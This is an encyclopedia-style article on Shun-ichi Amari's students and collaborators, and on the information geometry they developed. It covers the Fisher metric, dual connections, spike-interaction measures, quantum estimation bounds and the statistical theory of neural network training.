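# Shun-ichi Amari's students and collaborators in information geometry and neural learning

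## Who worked with Amari, and the geometry they shared

Shun-ichi Amari, born in Tokyo in 1936, is a Japanese mathematical engineer who works on neural networks, the theory of the brain and statistics. He founded information geometry, which treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space and studies it with differential geometry. Among the researchers who developed these ideas with him are Hiroshi Nagaoka, Noboru Murata, Kenji Fukumizu, Hyeyoung Park, Hiroyuki Nakahara, Tomoko Ozeki and Ryo Karakida. Few were formally his students. Most met him as young researchers with doctorates from elsewhere, or wrote papers with him late in his career.

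Amari took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1963, taught at Kyushu University for four years, then returned to Tokyo and stayed until 1996. *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025), the Kyoto Prize's profile accompanying his award, dates the start of his work at RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, to 1994, so he held both posts for about two years. He directed RIKEN's Brain Information Processing Group and, from 1997, a group on brain-style information systems in its Brain Science Institute, which he headed from 2003 to 2008. Since 2021 he has been a specially appointed professor at Teikyo University. These dates help identify who could have been his student, since he no longer had a chair at Tokyo after 1996.

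### Kondo and mathematical engineering

In his lecture abstract, published by the Kyoto Prize (2025), Amari recalls entering a newly established course in mathematical engineering that took only five students, and learning from its professors to pursue research without regard for the usual boundaries between fields.

Kazuo Kondo (1911–2001), one of the founders of that subject at Tokyo, supervised Amari. He also supervised Te Sun Han, according to Nagaoka's (2026) *量子系の情報幾何学と情報スペクトルを巡って*, a Kyoto lecture on the geometry and information theory of quantum systems. Han became a leading information theorist. He received his Tokyo doctorate in 1971 and the Claude E. Shannon Award in 2010, according to the Information Theory Society's *Biography*. Nagaoka learned information geometry from Amari and, after 1993, worked alongside Han at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. He regards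 Amari's and Han's methods as polar opposites that came out of one culture. He says that culture also influenced him, as someone who is neither a physicist nor a mathematician, and thinks this must have shaped his approach to quantum mechanics.

### Students, junior colleagues and co-authors

| Person | Doctorate | Tie to Amari | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Nagaoka | Osaka (graduate school to 1986), after a Tokyo master's in 1982 | Probably his master's student; co-author | Emeritus professor, University of Electro-Communications |
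| Noboru Murata | Tokyo, 1992 | Probably his doctoral student; later in his RIKEN group | Professor, Waseda University |
| Kenji Fukumizu | Kyoto, 1996 | Junior colleague at RIKEN, 1998–2000 | Professor, Institute of Statistical Mathematics |
| Hiroyuki Nakahara | Tokyo, 1997 | Junior colleague at RIKEN from 1997 | Team leader, RIKEN Center for Brain Science |
| Hyeyoung Park | Yonsei, 2000 | Researcher at his RIKEN institute, 2000–04; co-author | Professor, Kyungpook National University |
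| Tomoko Ozeki | No public details found | Co-author | Professor, Hosei University |
| Ryo Karakida | Tokyo, 2017, under Masato Okada | Co-author from 2014 | Senior researcher, AIST |

Nagaoka has the best claim to be called a student of Amari's. He met Amari between the autumn of 1979 and 1980, around the end of his first degree at Tokyo, and finished a master's thesis on dual connections and dually flat spaces in February 1982. That October Amari wrote a technical report under both their names. Nagaoka does not explicitly say that Amari supervised the thesis, but the sequence strongly suggests it. In April 1982 he moved to Osaka University for doctoral training in Suguru Arimoto's laboratory and left information geometry, returning gradually from 1986. The University of Electro-Communications' *Hiroshi NAGAOKA* confirms the Osaka doctorate.

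The evidence that Murata was Amari's student is circumstantial but fairly strong. He took all three of his degrees at Tokyo while Amari was a professor in the same faculty. His master's thesis was on neural networks in which active cells suppress others, a mechanism Amari had analysed in 1977. His doctoral thesis was on the statistics of learning from large amounts of data. Murata names no supervisor in *Biography*, but he lists a post as research associate in Tokyo's department of mathematical engineering from 1992 to 1996, followed by three years at RIKEN in the two groups that Amari directed.

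Three of the seven, Murata, Nakahara and Fukumizu, overlapped in the same RIKEN laboratory from January 1998 to January 2000. All three give their address as the Laboratory for Information Synthesis, Murata from October 1997. The laboratory was almost certainly Amari's own, because Murata places it inside Amari's group, and the RIKEN Center for Brain Science's *LAB HEAD Hiroyuki Nakahara* describes Nakahara as joining "Shun-ichi Amari's laboratory" after his doctorate.

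Fukumizu and Nakahara had both completed their training when they arrived at RIKEN. Fukumizu took a first degree in mathematics at Kyoto in 1989 and went straight into research and development at Ricoh, the office-equipment maker, where he stayed until the end of 1997. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *Biography* dates his Kyoto doctorate to 1996, so he earned it while working at Ricoh. After two years at RIKEN, he left for the institute in Tokyo, where he still works. Nakahara's doctorate, from a different Tokyo department, was on how animals and people make decisions in sequence, and he spent more than two years of it as a visiting student in San Diego. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Nakahara, 2019) names no doctoral supervisor, but it lists fourteen journal articles with Amari between 2001 and 2006, most of them on how groups of nerve cells carry information. Nakahara set up his own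 RIKEN laboratory in 2006.

Park joined the Brain Science Institute in 2000, just after completing a doctorate at Yonsei University in Seoul, and left in 2004 for a post at Kyungpook National University. Amari was deputy director and then director of the institute in those years. Kyungpook's page *Hyeyoung Park* lists neither a doctoral supervisor nor a RIKEN laboratory, so Park is included here on the basis of joint research with Amari on training neural networks. Park was still publishing on the natural gradient, Amari's method of training networks, in 2019, according to the bibliography dblp.

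Ozeki is the least documented of these collaborators. The National Institute of Informatics' *Ozeki Tomoko*, an entry in Japan's database of research grants, lists Ozeki at Tokai University from 2009 and at Hosei by 2026, but gives no degrees. It also lists a grant from 2009 to 2013 for work on plateaus, the long stretches of training in which a network's error hardly falls. Ozeki and Amari returned to the subject in a 2018 paper with Karakida, Okada and Yuki Yoshida. A more recent grant is for using machine learning to inspect reinforced concrete by the sound it makes when struck.

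Karakida, who belongs to a much later generation, studied physics at Tokyo and finished his doctorate there under Okada in 2017, two decades after Amari had left the university. He began publishing with Amari, his senior co-author, in 2014, while still a graduate student, and continued after moving to Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The National Institute of Informatics' *Karakida Ryo* lists joint articles from 2017 to 2023, several of them on the Fisher information of deep networks.

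Neurotree's academic family tree, *Shun-ichi Amari*, does not settle the doubtful cases. Its users supply the entries, and none of the seven appears among his trainees. Nakahara is missing even though he certainly worked in Amari's laboratory, so a missing name means little.

Amari's wider circle of collaborators was international. Klaus-Robert Müller worked with him on neural network theory as a visiting scholar at Tokyo in 1994/95, according to *Honorary Doctorate for Shun-ichi Amari*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin AI institute that Müller co-directs. Müller is now professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Berlin. Murata went from Tokyo to a Berlin computing institute in September 1995. Andrzej Cichocki wrote with Amari and Howard Yang on blind signal separation, the problem of recovering several signals from recordings that mix them together. Neurotree lists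 Si Wu and Masafumi Oizumi as postdoctoral researchers under Amari at RIKEN. Wu co-wrote six of the fourteen articles that Nakahara wrote with Amari. Oizumi later worked with Amari and Karakida on deep networks and on the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

### A family of distributions as a surface

These researchers worked on nerve cells, quantum states and deep networks, and they could exchange methods because they pictured their problems in the same way. They started from a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions indexed by adjustable numbers called parameters. The simplest example is a coin that lands heads with probability p. Each value of p gives one distribution over heads and tails, and these distributions form a curve as p varies. A process with three possible outcomes has two free parameters, because the three probabilities must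 add up to one, so its distributions form a surface. With n + 1 outcomes, the space of distributions has n dimensions.

A neural network fits this picture once probabilities are added to it. In *Elucidate Learning Principles With Mathematics*, Murata considers all the machines that a single design can produce as its n parameters vary. These machines form an n-dimensional space with the parameters as coordinates, and training moves the machine from point to point within it. An ordinary network always gives the same output for a given input, so theorists introduce probabilities by treating the output as a prediction with random noise around it. Murata notes that training a machine as if it were random works well, even if it will behave deterministically in use.

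Coordinates alone do not say how far apart two points are. A coin's p can rise from 0.50 to 0.51, or from 0.01 to 0.02. The change in p is the same, but in the second case heads become twice as common, and anyone counting tosses would notice much sooner. The Fisher information corrects for this. It measures how easily data reveal a small change in a parameter, and for one parameter θ the formula is

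g(θ) = Σ (1/p(ω)) · (dp(ω)/dθ)²

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes ω. For the coin θ is p itself. The probability of heads is p, which changes at rate 1, and the probability of tails is 1 − p, which changes at rate −1. Both rates square to 1, so

g(p) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, g is 4, and at p = 0.01 it is about 101. The length of a small step along the curve is the change in p multiplied by the square root of g. A change of 0.01 in p therefore has length 0.02 for the fair coin and about 0.10 for the heavily biased one.

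Those lengths correspond to numbers of tosses. After n tosses the observed share of heads has a standard error, its typical distance from the true p, of 1/√(n·g). Getting that error down to 0.01 takes 2,500 tosses of the fair coin and only 99 of the biased one. (The second figure is rough, since 99 tosses of such a coin produce about one head.)

With several parameters the Fisher information becomes a matrix, which assigns a length to a small step in any direction. Its entries are

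gᵢⱼ = E[(∂ᵢ log p)(∂ⱼ log p)]

where E is the average over data from the model and ∂ᵢ is the rate of change with respect to the i-th parameter. The diagonal entries measure each parameter separately. An off-diagonal entry is large when changes to two parameters affect the data in similar ways, so that an observer has trouble telling them apart. In the extreme case two changes cancel exactly: the parameters move, the distribution stays where it is, and the step has length zero. The matrix then has no inverse. Neural networks run into this often.

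The lengths do not depend on the coordinate used to label the points. Gamblers might describe the coin by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than p. In that coordinate, the Fisher information of the fair coin is 0.25 instead of 4, and the step from p = 0.50 to 0.51 is 0.04 instead of 0.01. The length is still √0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02. Amari (2019), in *The 23rd Takagi Lectures*, traces the field to the search for invariant structure in families of distributions. He explains that invariance determines the metric, which is the rule for measuring lengths, and a further quantity from which a pair of connections follows.

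### Divergence between distant points

Fisher information compares a distribution with its immediate neighbours. For two distributions p and q that may lie far apart, information geometers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(ω) log(p(ω)/q(ω))

If the data come from p but someone believes they come from q, the divergence is the average evidence each observation provides against that belief. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

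The divergence also changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads one time in a hundred. If the coin is fair and the observer believes it is the biased one, the divergence is about 1.61 per toss (using natural logarithms), because half the tosses are heads, which the observer expects to be rare. If the coin is biased and the observer believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.64. A long run of tails will refute that belief too, but a single tail is unsurprising.

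When two distributions are close, the divergence is nearly symmetric and roughly equals half the squared length that the Fisher information assigns to the step between them. For the coin moving from 0.50 to 0.51, both calculations give 0.0002. From 0.01 to 0.02, the divergence is 0.0031, but the Fisher approximation gives 0.0051. They differ because doubling p is not a small step, and the Fisher information falls from 101 to 51 along the way.

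The divergence also connects this geometry to learning. Maximum likelihood, a common way to fit a model, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a model of coins or dice, this means finding the point on the surface with the smallest divergence from the observed frequencies, where p is the observed frequencies and q is the model.

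## Dual geometry, from Nagaoka's thesis to quantum states and nerve signals

In ordinary geometry, dropping a perpendicular from a point to a surface locates the closest point on that surface. Doing the same with probability distributions requires a rule for which paths count as straight. Information geometry uses two such rules together, and Nagaoka's early work with Amari explained how the two are related.

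### Two kinds of straight line

One way to travel from a distribution p to another, r, is to mix them. A fraction t of the way along, outcome ω has probability (1 − t)p(ω) + t·r(ω). The other way is to mix the logarithms and rescale:

log qₜ(ω) = (1 − t) log p(ω) + t log r(ω) − ψ(t)

where ψ(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. Halfway between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred, the mixture path has reached a 25.5% chance of heads. The exponential path has reached 9.1%, because it averages the log-odds. With a coin the two paths run through the same points at different speeds. With three or more outcomes they are usually different curves.

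Each kind of line comes from a connection, a rule for carrying a direction from one point to another. The mixture connection, or m-connection, keeps the change in each probability the same. The exponential connection, or e-connection, keeps the change in each log-probability the same, except that it subtracts a constant so that the changes average zero at the new point. Both are flat, meaning that each has coordinates in which its straight lines are described by linear equations.

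Neither connection preserves length. Suppose a direction at the fair coin has length 2. Carrying it to the heavily biased coin by the m-connection increases its length to about 10, while using the e-connection reduces it to about 0.4. The product of the two lengths is still 4, which is an example of duality. When the e-connection carries one direction and the m-connection carries another, their inner product, which combines their lengths with the angle between them, does not change.

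The formulas in Nagaoka's Kyoto lecture show why. The inner product is a sum over outcomes, and each term multiplies a change in log-probability along one direction by a change in probability along the other. The m-connection does not alter the changes in probability. The e-connection subtracts a constant from the changes in log-probability, but this does not affect the sum because changes in probability always add up to zero.

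### A right angle between distributions

Duality leads to a version of Pythagoras's theorem. For any three distributions, writing out the Kullback–Leibler divergences and cancelling terms gives

D(p‖q) + D(q‖r) − D(p‖r) = Σ (p(ω) − q(ω)) (log r(ω) − log q(ω))

The right-hand side is the inner product, at q, of the mixture line towards p and the exponential line towards r. If those lines meet at a right angle, it is zero, and

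D(p‖r) = D(p‖q) + D(q‖r)

There are no squares because the divergence already behaves like half a squared length for nearby points.

This solves the problem of finding the closest point for a large class of models, those that contain the whole exponential line through any two of their members. If the mixture line from p meets such a model at right angles at q, then every other member r is further from p than q is, by exactly D(q‖r). So q is the only closest point, and there are no false minima. Geometers call q the projection of p onto the model.

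The theorem also holds outside probability. Nagaoka explains that on any dually flat space, exactly one function is positive between distinct points and satisfies the general form of the three-point relation. On the space of probability distributions, that function is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Forty-three years to a journal

Much of this had precursors. *Half a century of information geometry, part 1* (Matsuzoe, 2023) traces pairs of connections that jointly preserve a metric to A. Norden in 1937 and, independently, R. N. Sen in the 1940s. The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that invariance singles out the Fisher metric and a one-parameter family of connections. He published a Pythagorean theorem for the Kullback–Leibler divergence in 1968 and set out the whole theory in a Russian book in 1972. Amari's conference slides, *Information Geometry*, also credit Bradley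 Efron's 1975 work on the curvature of statistical models and A. P. Dawid's e- and m-connections of the same year.

In October 1982, eight months after Nagaoka finished his thesis, Amari wrote up a general theory in the report *Differential Geometry of Smooth Families of Probability Distributions*. Nagaoka and Amari arranged the connections in a family labelled by a number α, with the exponential connection at 1 and the mixture connection at −1. The connections for α and −α are dual, so if a space is flat under one, it is flat under the other, and a divergence then follows from the geometry. Chentsov had proved his theorem for probability distributions, but the new theory needed only a metric and two flat connections, so it could be used elsewhere. Matsuzoe credits this generality for the field's spread into other mathematical sciences.

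Credit is hard to divide between the two men. Amari published work on "dualistic structures" under his own name in the same year, in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families* (1982). His slides list duality beside both that paper and the joint report, but they list the Pythagorean theorem only beside the report.

The report did not get into a journal. Amari's slides list three attempts: a probability journal, which used seven reviewers; the *Zeitschrift für Wahrscheinlichkeitstheorie*, followed by the remark "geometry has nothing to do with statistics"; and the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, with the note "Shannon Theory, now well-known". Only the order of the lines connects each remark to a journal. Amari's own paper fared better, and the British statistician David Cox supported the subject. He visited Japan in 1983 and held a workshop in London the following year.

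Most readers therefore met the theory in *Methods of Information Geometry*, which Amari and Nagaoka published in Japanese in 1993 and in English in 2000. The journal *Information Geometry* finally printed the report in January 2026. By then Nagaoka had extended the dual construction to Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Advances in information geometry* (Ciaglia, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection that includes a survey built partly on that work.

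### Separating firing rates from interaction

Neuroscientists who record several nerve cells at once want to know whether the cells fire together more often than their separate firing rates would explain. Nakahara and Amari (2002), in *Information-Geometric Measure for Neural Spikes*, used the dual geometry to separate the two effects. They divided time into short bins and recorded a 1 for a cell that fired in a bin and a 0 for one that stayed silent. For two cells, the log-linear model is

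log p(x₁, x₂) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁₂x₁x₂ − ψ

This is exact, since two cells have four firing patterns and so three free probabilities, matched by three coefficients. Solving for the last coefficient gives

θ₁₂ = log( p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₀₁p₁₀) )

where p₁₁ is the probability that both cells fire, p₀₀ that neither does, and so on. It is zero only when the cells fire independently.

Statisticians already knew θ₁₂ well. The geometry contributed the fact that it is at right angles to both firing rates under the Fisher metric, so in large samples an error in estimating the rates does not affect the error in estimating the interaction. The ordinary correlation coefficient lacks this property.

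Suppose that both cells are silent in 70% of bins, and that each of the other three patterns occurs in 10%. Each cell fires in 20% of bins, and the interaction is log(0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.1)) = log 7, or about 1.95. The closest independent model keeps the two rates and sets the interaction to zero:

| | Neither fires | Only cell 2 | Only cell 1 | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
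| Closest independent model | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Now let r be the uniform distribution, in which every pattern has probability 0.25. The observed and independent probabilities differ by 0.06 in every column, with signs +, −, −, +, so the right-hand side of the three-point relation is −0.06 × log(0.64 × 0.04 / (0.16 × 0.16)) = −0.06 × log 1 = 0. The angle is therefore a right angle, and the divergences add. The divergence from the observed distribution to the independent model is 0.060 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the divergence from the independent model to the uniform distribution is 0.385 nats, for a total of 0.446 nats after rounding. The first is due to interaction, and the second reflects firing rates below one half.

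Nakahara and Amari tested the measure on simulated spikes, for which they knew the true interaction. In one simulation of 2,000 trials, two cells fired in 4% of bins during a control period and in 12% during a later one. With the probabilities they chose, the correlation coefficient nearly triples, from 0.04 to 0.11, while θ₁₂ changes little, from 0.74 to 0.84. The interaction in the later period differed significantly from that of independent firing but not from that in the control period. An experimenter who tested only against independence, as many did, could have mistaken an interaction already present in the control period for a response to the task.

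The same construction works for larger groups. With three cells, a coefficient θ₁₂₃ measures what remains after accounting for the rates and pairs. In another simulation, two periods had almost identical rates and pairwise correlations, but all three cells fired together in 0.4% of bins in one period and 0.01% in the other. θ₁₂₃ was about 0.07 in the first and −5.8 in the second, so an analysis of pairs alone would have missed a large difference. When θ₁₂₃ is not zero, the coefficients for pairs no longer measure purely pairwise interaction, because no set of coordinates puts rates, pairs and triples all at right angles to one another, although the divergence still splits into three parts.

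The method can also divide the information that firing carries about a stimulus or a choice into a part due to rates and a part due to interaction. In a simulation, the cells began firing together more often under one of two stimuli while their individual rates stayed fixed. Almost all of the resulting increase in information was in the interaction part.

Larger groups of cells require much more data. Ten cells have 1,023 free probabilities, and Nakahara and Amari considered 1,200 trials about as many as an experimenter might hope for. They reduced the problem to ten numbers by assuming that all groups of the same size interact alike. Even then, they failed to detect a tenth-order interaction they had built into the simulation, because eight or more cells never fired together in the sample.

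A positive θ₁₂ also does not show that two cells are connected, because unconnected cells that receive the same input can fire together. Nakahara and Amari acknowledge that their measure cannot determine the underlying interaction. Nie, Fellous and Tatsuno found that in simulated networks, where the wiring is known, the pairwise measure rose in proportion to the sum of the connection strengths between two cells (*Information-geometric measures estimate neural interactions during oscillatory brain states*, 2014). This result is encouraging, but the sum does not show which cell drives the other, and real brains may not behave like the model.

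### Murata on boosting and the EM algorithm

Murata applied the same idea of projection to methods that learn in repeated steps. The EM algorithm fits a model when some data are missing, by alternately estimating the missing part and refitting the model. Geometrically, it moves between two surfaces, one containing the distributions compatible with the observed data and the other containing those in the model. Each step is a projection that brings the point on one surface closer to the point on the other. Murata surveyed this family of methods with Hideitsu Hino and Shotaro Akaho in the special issue that Matsuzoe introduced. Boosting combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one, giving more weight at each round to the examples misclassified in earlier rounds. With Shinto Eguchi and others, Murata showed that successive rounds also form right-angled triangles, under a broader class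 of divergences. The geometry explains why each step makes progress, but it does not guarantee that EM finds the best solution when the model surface is curved.

### Which quantum metric is flat

Nagaoka began moving into quantum information in 1986, when the subject was small in Japan. He recalls physicists asking what physical system he had in mind and what anyone would want to estimate. A density matrix ρ describes a quantum state. It is the counterpart of a list of probabilities because its eigenvalues are positive and add up to one. The product of two matrices, unlike that of two numbers, can depend on their order, so the usual definition of the Fisher information does not carry over directly.

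The classical formula uses the rate of change of log p, which is the change in p divided by p. One matrix can be divided by another from the left, from the right or by some average of the two, and each reasonable choice gives a different metric. Chentsov had shown that essentially only one classical metric ensures that processing the data never makes distributions easier to tell apart, but Dénes Petz showed that infinitely many quantum metrics meet the corresponding condition.

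Nagaoka builds a dual geometry by keeping the mixture connection, which carries over to quantum states because density matrices can be averaged. He then picks a metric and defines the e-connection as the dual of the mixture connection under that metric. This e-connection always has zero curvature, but it usually has torsion, so small parallelograms made by carrying two directions along each other fail to close. When it does, no coordinates can straighten all the lines, and the space is not dually flat.

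Only the Bogoliubov–Kubo–Mori (BKM) metric, up to a constant factor, avoids this. It pairs the change in ρ with the change in log ρ, just as the classical metric pairs changes in p and log p. Since log ρ is a function of the state, its entries can serve as coordinates, and the parallelograms close. The other metrics replace the change in log ρ with a matrix that is not the change in any function of the state. In *On the Uniqueness of the Chentsov Metric in Quantum Information Geometry*, Grasselli and Streater defined the exponential connection directly, by adding logarithms of states, and proved that only multiples of the BKM metric make it dual to the mixture connection. The divergence for this geometry is the quantum relative entropy, tr[ρ(log ρ − log σ)], where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

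Although the BKM metric gives a flat geometry, the important metric for estimating an unknown parameter comes from the symmetric logarithmic derivative (SLD), which averages left and right division. The SLD metric sets a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, and for a single parameter a suitable measurement reaches that limit. Nagaoka regards the geometry of this metric as important but weak compared with its classical counterpart.

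### Two quantities that cannot be measured together

With two unknown parameters, the best measurement for one may be incompatible with the best measurement for the other. The SLD limits then hold separately, but no single measurement need reach both. In 1989 Nagaoka derived a stricter limit for experimenters who measure copies of a state one at a time. For m copies, the two variances satisfy

Var₁ + Var₂ ≥ (1/m) · min { tr[ρX₁²] + tr[ρX₂²] + ‖√ρ (X₁X₂ − X₂X₁) √ρ‖ }

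The minimum is taken over pairs of matrices X₁ and X₂ that represent unbiased estimates, and the double bars denote the sum of a matrix's singular values, a measure of its size. The last term is the amount added by incompatibility, and it is zero if the order of multiplication makes no difference.

*Ultimate sensitivity of multiparameter estimation in quantum sensing with undetected photons* (April 2026) applies Nagaoka's bound to a technique in which one photon, often infrared, passes through a sample while the experimenter detects a partner photon that never touched it. The paper derives the limits for estimating the sample's transmission t and phase shift together. For a single pass, the combined variance per detected photon would be 1 − t² + 1/t² if the two measurements did not interfere. Nagaoka's bound is (√(1 − t²) + 1/t)². At t = 0.8, the interference therefore raises the limit from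 1.92 to 3.42.

The experimenter can attain the higher figure with a simple procedure, choosing at random which quantity to measure for each photon. At t = 0.8, it is best to measure transmission on about a third of the photons and phase on the rest. The procedure requires a rough idea of the phase beforehand. Measuring many photons jointly could approach 1.92, but ordinary detectors register them one by one, so Nagaoka's figure is the relevant target for most laboratories.

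The bound is exact for any two parameters of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, as *Tight Cramér-Rao type bounds for multiparameter quantum metrology through conic programming* (2022) explains. In general it is only a lower limit, which the best measurement may not reach. Masahito Hayashi extended it to more than two observables, and later work put the resulting Nagaoka–Hayashi bound into a form that computers can solve efficiently. Suzuki adapted the bound to Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior distribution over the unknowns, and asked whether measurements can always attain it.

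The answers so far are partial. *Measurement incompatibility in Bayesian multiparameter quantum estimation* (2025) uses Nagaoka's explicit measurement for 2 × 2 matrices to show that the Bayesian bound, too, is exact for two parameters of one qubit. Bia and Gagatsos studied all three parameters of a noisy qubit rotation in *Saturating the Bayesian Nagaoka-Hayashi bound* (2026). With up to four parallel uses of the rotation, their optimised strategies matched the bound to within numerical precision at every noise level they tried. They present this as numerical evidence, and there is still no general proof.

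Nagaoka's other main contribution to quantum theory, a quantum version of information spectra, owes more to Han than to Amari. He learned of information spectra after joining Han's group in 1993, the year Han and Sergio Verdú published the first paper on them. Classical results on compressing data or distinguishing two sources usually assume that successive symbols are independent, so that the average log-probability settles to a single number. Han and Verdú dropped this assumption and studied the whole spread of values of this average as the sequence grows. Nagaoka found a quantum counterpart by looking at where the matrix ρₙ − eⁿᵃσₙ has negative eigenvalues, for two sequences of states ρₙ and σₙ and a threshold a. He and Hayashi used it to prove general theorems on sending messages through quantum channels, published in 2003, and on telling two sequences of quantum states apart, published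 in 2007.

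## How neural networks learn: error, redundancy and the natural gradient

Maximum likelihood fits a network to a limited sample, so some other network would usually do better on new data, and the training error underestimates the error on new data. In the early 1990s Murata and Amari calculated the size of this underestimate. Their results assume that every parameter affects the network's output. Much of Amari's later work with Fukumizu, Park and Ozeki concerns networks in which some parameters do not.

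### Predicting the error on new data

Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, wanted to choose the number of hidden units, the units between a network's input and its output. Extra units let a network fit its training examples more closely, but past some point they make its predictions worse. The network information criterion (NIC) estimates the error on new data as

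NIC = training error + (1/t) · tr(GQ⁻¹)

where t is the number of training examples. G and Q are matrices with a row and a column for each parameter. G measures how much the gradient of the loss varies from one example to the next, and Q is the average curvature of the loss. Variable gradients let the accidents of the sample push the fitted parameters away from their best values, while high curvature holds them closer. Half of the correction is the harm this displacement does on new data. The other half is the amount by which it lowers the training error.

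If the model contains the true distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, G and Q both equal the Fisher information matrix. The trace is then m, the number of parameters, and the correction is m/t. Apart from a factor of two, this is AIC, the criterion that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1974.

The two criteria differ when the model is wrong. Suppose someone estimates the mean of measurements using a bell curve with variance 1, when the true variance is 4. The model has one parameter, so Akaike's formula gives a correction of 1/t. The other criterion gives 4/t, because G is 4 and Q is 1. Kei Takeuchi had found the same correction for the log-likelihood in 1976, and Murata and colleagues extended it to other losses, including those with a penalty for complexity.

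They also credit Takeuchi with a warning that users of AIC often missed. On a single training set, chance moves the training error by an amount of order 1/√t, which is much larger than a correction of order 1/t. When one network is a special case of another, their chance errors are nearly equal and cancel in the comparison. The criterion can therefore help decide whether to add hidden units, but not which of two unrelated designs to choose.

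### When to stop training

Practitioners had long believed that error on new data falls early in training and then rises again. They usually dealt with this by early stopping, in which they held out some examples and stopped training when the error on them was lowest. In *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (1997), Amari, Murata, Müller and colleagues asked how much early stopping helps. They assumed that a "teacher" network of the same design had generated the data, that the Fisher matrix had an inverse, and that the examples far outnumbered the parameters.

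Under these assumptions, the parameters approach their final values along a straight line, and the best place to stop is the point on that line nearest the teacher. Half the time, the line reaches its end from the side away from the teacher, so the end is the nearest point and stopping early only does harm. The other half of the time, stopping early helps, but with many parameters the line is usually almost at right angles to the direction of the teacher, so the gain is tiny. On average, stopping at exactly the best point helps only as much as removing half a parameter from the network.

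In practice nobody knows that moment, and the held-out examples are lost to training. Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, an earlier conference version, give the average excess error, meaning the error beyond the teacher's own randomness, as

(2m − 1)/(4rt) + 1/(4(1 − r)t)

where r is the share of examples used for training. The best share to hold out is 1/(1 + √(2m − 1)), or about 1/√(2m) for large m. With 100 parameters the exact formula gives 6.6% and the approximation 7%. Even this split leaves the excess error about 14% higher than training to the end on all the data, for which it is m/2t. Holding out 20% would make it about 27% higher.

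The team tested the theory on simulated classifiers with 108 parameters. With more than about 30 examples per parameter, training to the end worked best, and among the early-stopping runs, holding out about 7% of the examples worked best, as predicted. With fewer examples, early stopping improved predictions considerably. The team acknowledged that real datasets often have fewer than 30 examples per parameter, so early stopping can still help in practice. When examples barely outnumbered parameters, they recommended other methods, because splitting a small dataset wastes too much of it.

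### Redundant hidden units

Both theories need the Fisher matrix to have an inverse, and in a neural network it may not. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = w₁ tanh(J₁x) + w₂ tanh(J₂x)

If J₁ = J₂ = J, this becomes (w₁ + w₂) tanh(Jx). Only the sum of the output weights affects the result, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same function as 3 and −2. Changing w₁ has the same effect on the output as changing w₂, so two rows of the Fisher matrix are identical. The effects of changing J₁ and J₂ are also proportional to each other. Data can therefore reveal movement in at most two of the four parameter directions.

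In 1996 Fukumizu proved that the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer is singular if and only if a smaller network could compute the same function. That requires a hidden unit with no effect on the output, a hidden unit whose output doesn't depend on its inputs, or two hidden units whose incoming weights and biases are the same or exactly opposite.

In 1993, Hagiwara, Toda and Usui blamed singular points for AIC's poor performance on neural networks. Murata and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty but expected that a limiting value of tr(GQ⁻¹) would still work. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) gave up that expectation in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, stating that the 1994 theory does not hold at singular points and that AIC is not justified there.

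A hidden unit v·tanh(w·x) outputs zero when v is zero, whatever w is. If the data are pure noise, maximum likelihood is therefore free to use any w, and it selects the one that happens to match the noise best. In an ordinary model, twice the log-likelihood gained by fitting noise equals, on average, the number of parameters, however large the sample. Fukumizu showed in 2003 that in networks with redundant units this gain can grow with the logarithm of the sample size. AIC's fixed penalty per parameter is then too small, so it tends to select networks that are too big.

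Sumio Watanabe studied the same singular points from a Bayesian standpoint. A Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings, giving more weight to those that explain the data well. Infinitely many settings of a large network reproduce a given smaller one, so even a smooth prior over the parameters strongly favours the smaller network. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to show that the excess error is λ/t, where λ equals m/2 for an ordinary model and can be much smaller at a singular point. Redundant units can thus greatly increase the error of a maximum likelihood fit while adding little to that of a Bayesian average. However, Amari, Park and Ozeki noted in 2006 that no theory explained how to choose the prior.

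### How redundancy can stall training

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed that redundancy can also slow training. A network is at a critical point when the gradient of its error is zero. If two copies with the same incoming weights u replace one hidden unit of a small network at such a point, and divide its output weight v between them as sv and (1 − s)v, the larger network computes the same function for every s and its gradient is still zero. The small network's critical point therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

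Whether training can leave the line depends on what happens when the two copies' incoming weights move apart. To leading order, the change in error is proportional to s(1 − s) and depends on the matrix

A = v Σ ℓ′ φ″(u·x) xxᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output, and φ″ is the second derivative of the hidden unit's response. Suppose the small network was at a strict local minimum. If A is positive in every direction, the points with s between 0 and 1 are local minima, and the rest of the line consists of saddles, where the error falls in some directions and rises in others. If A is negative in every direction, the points with s between 0 and 1 are saddles and the rest are local minima. If A is positive in some directions and negative in others, every point on the line is a saddle.

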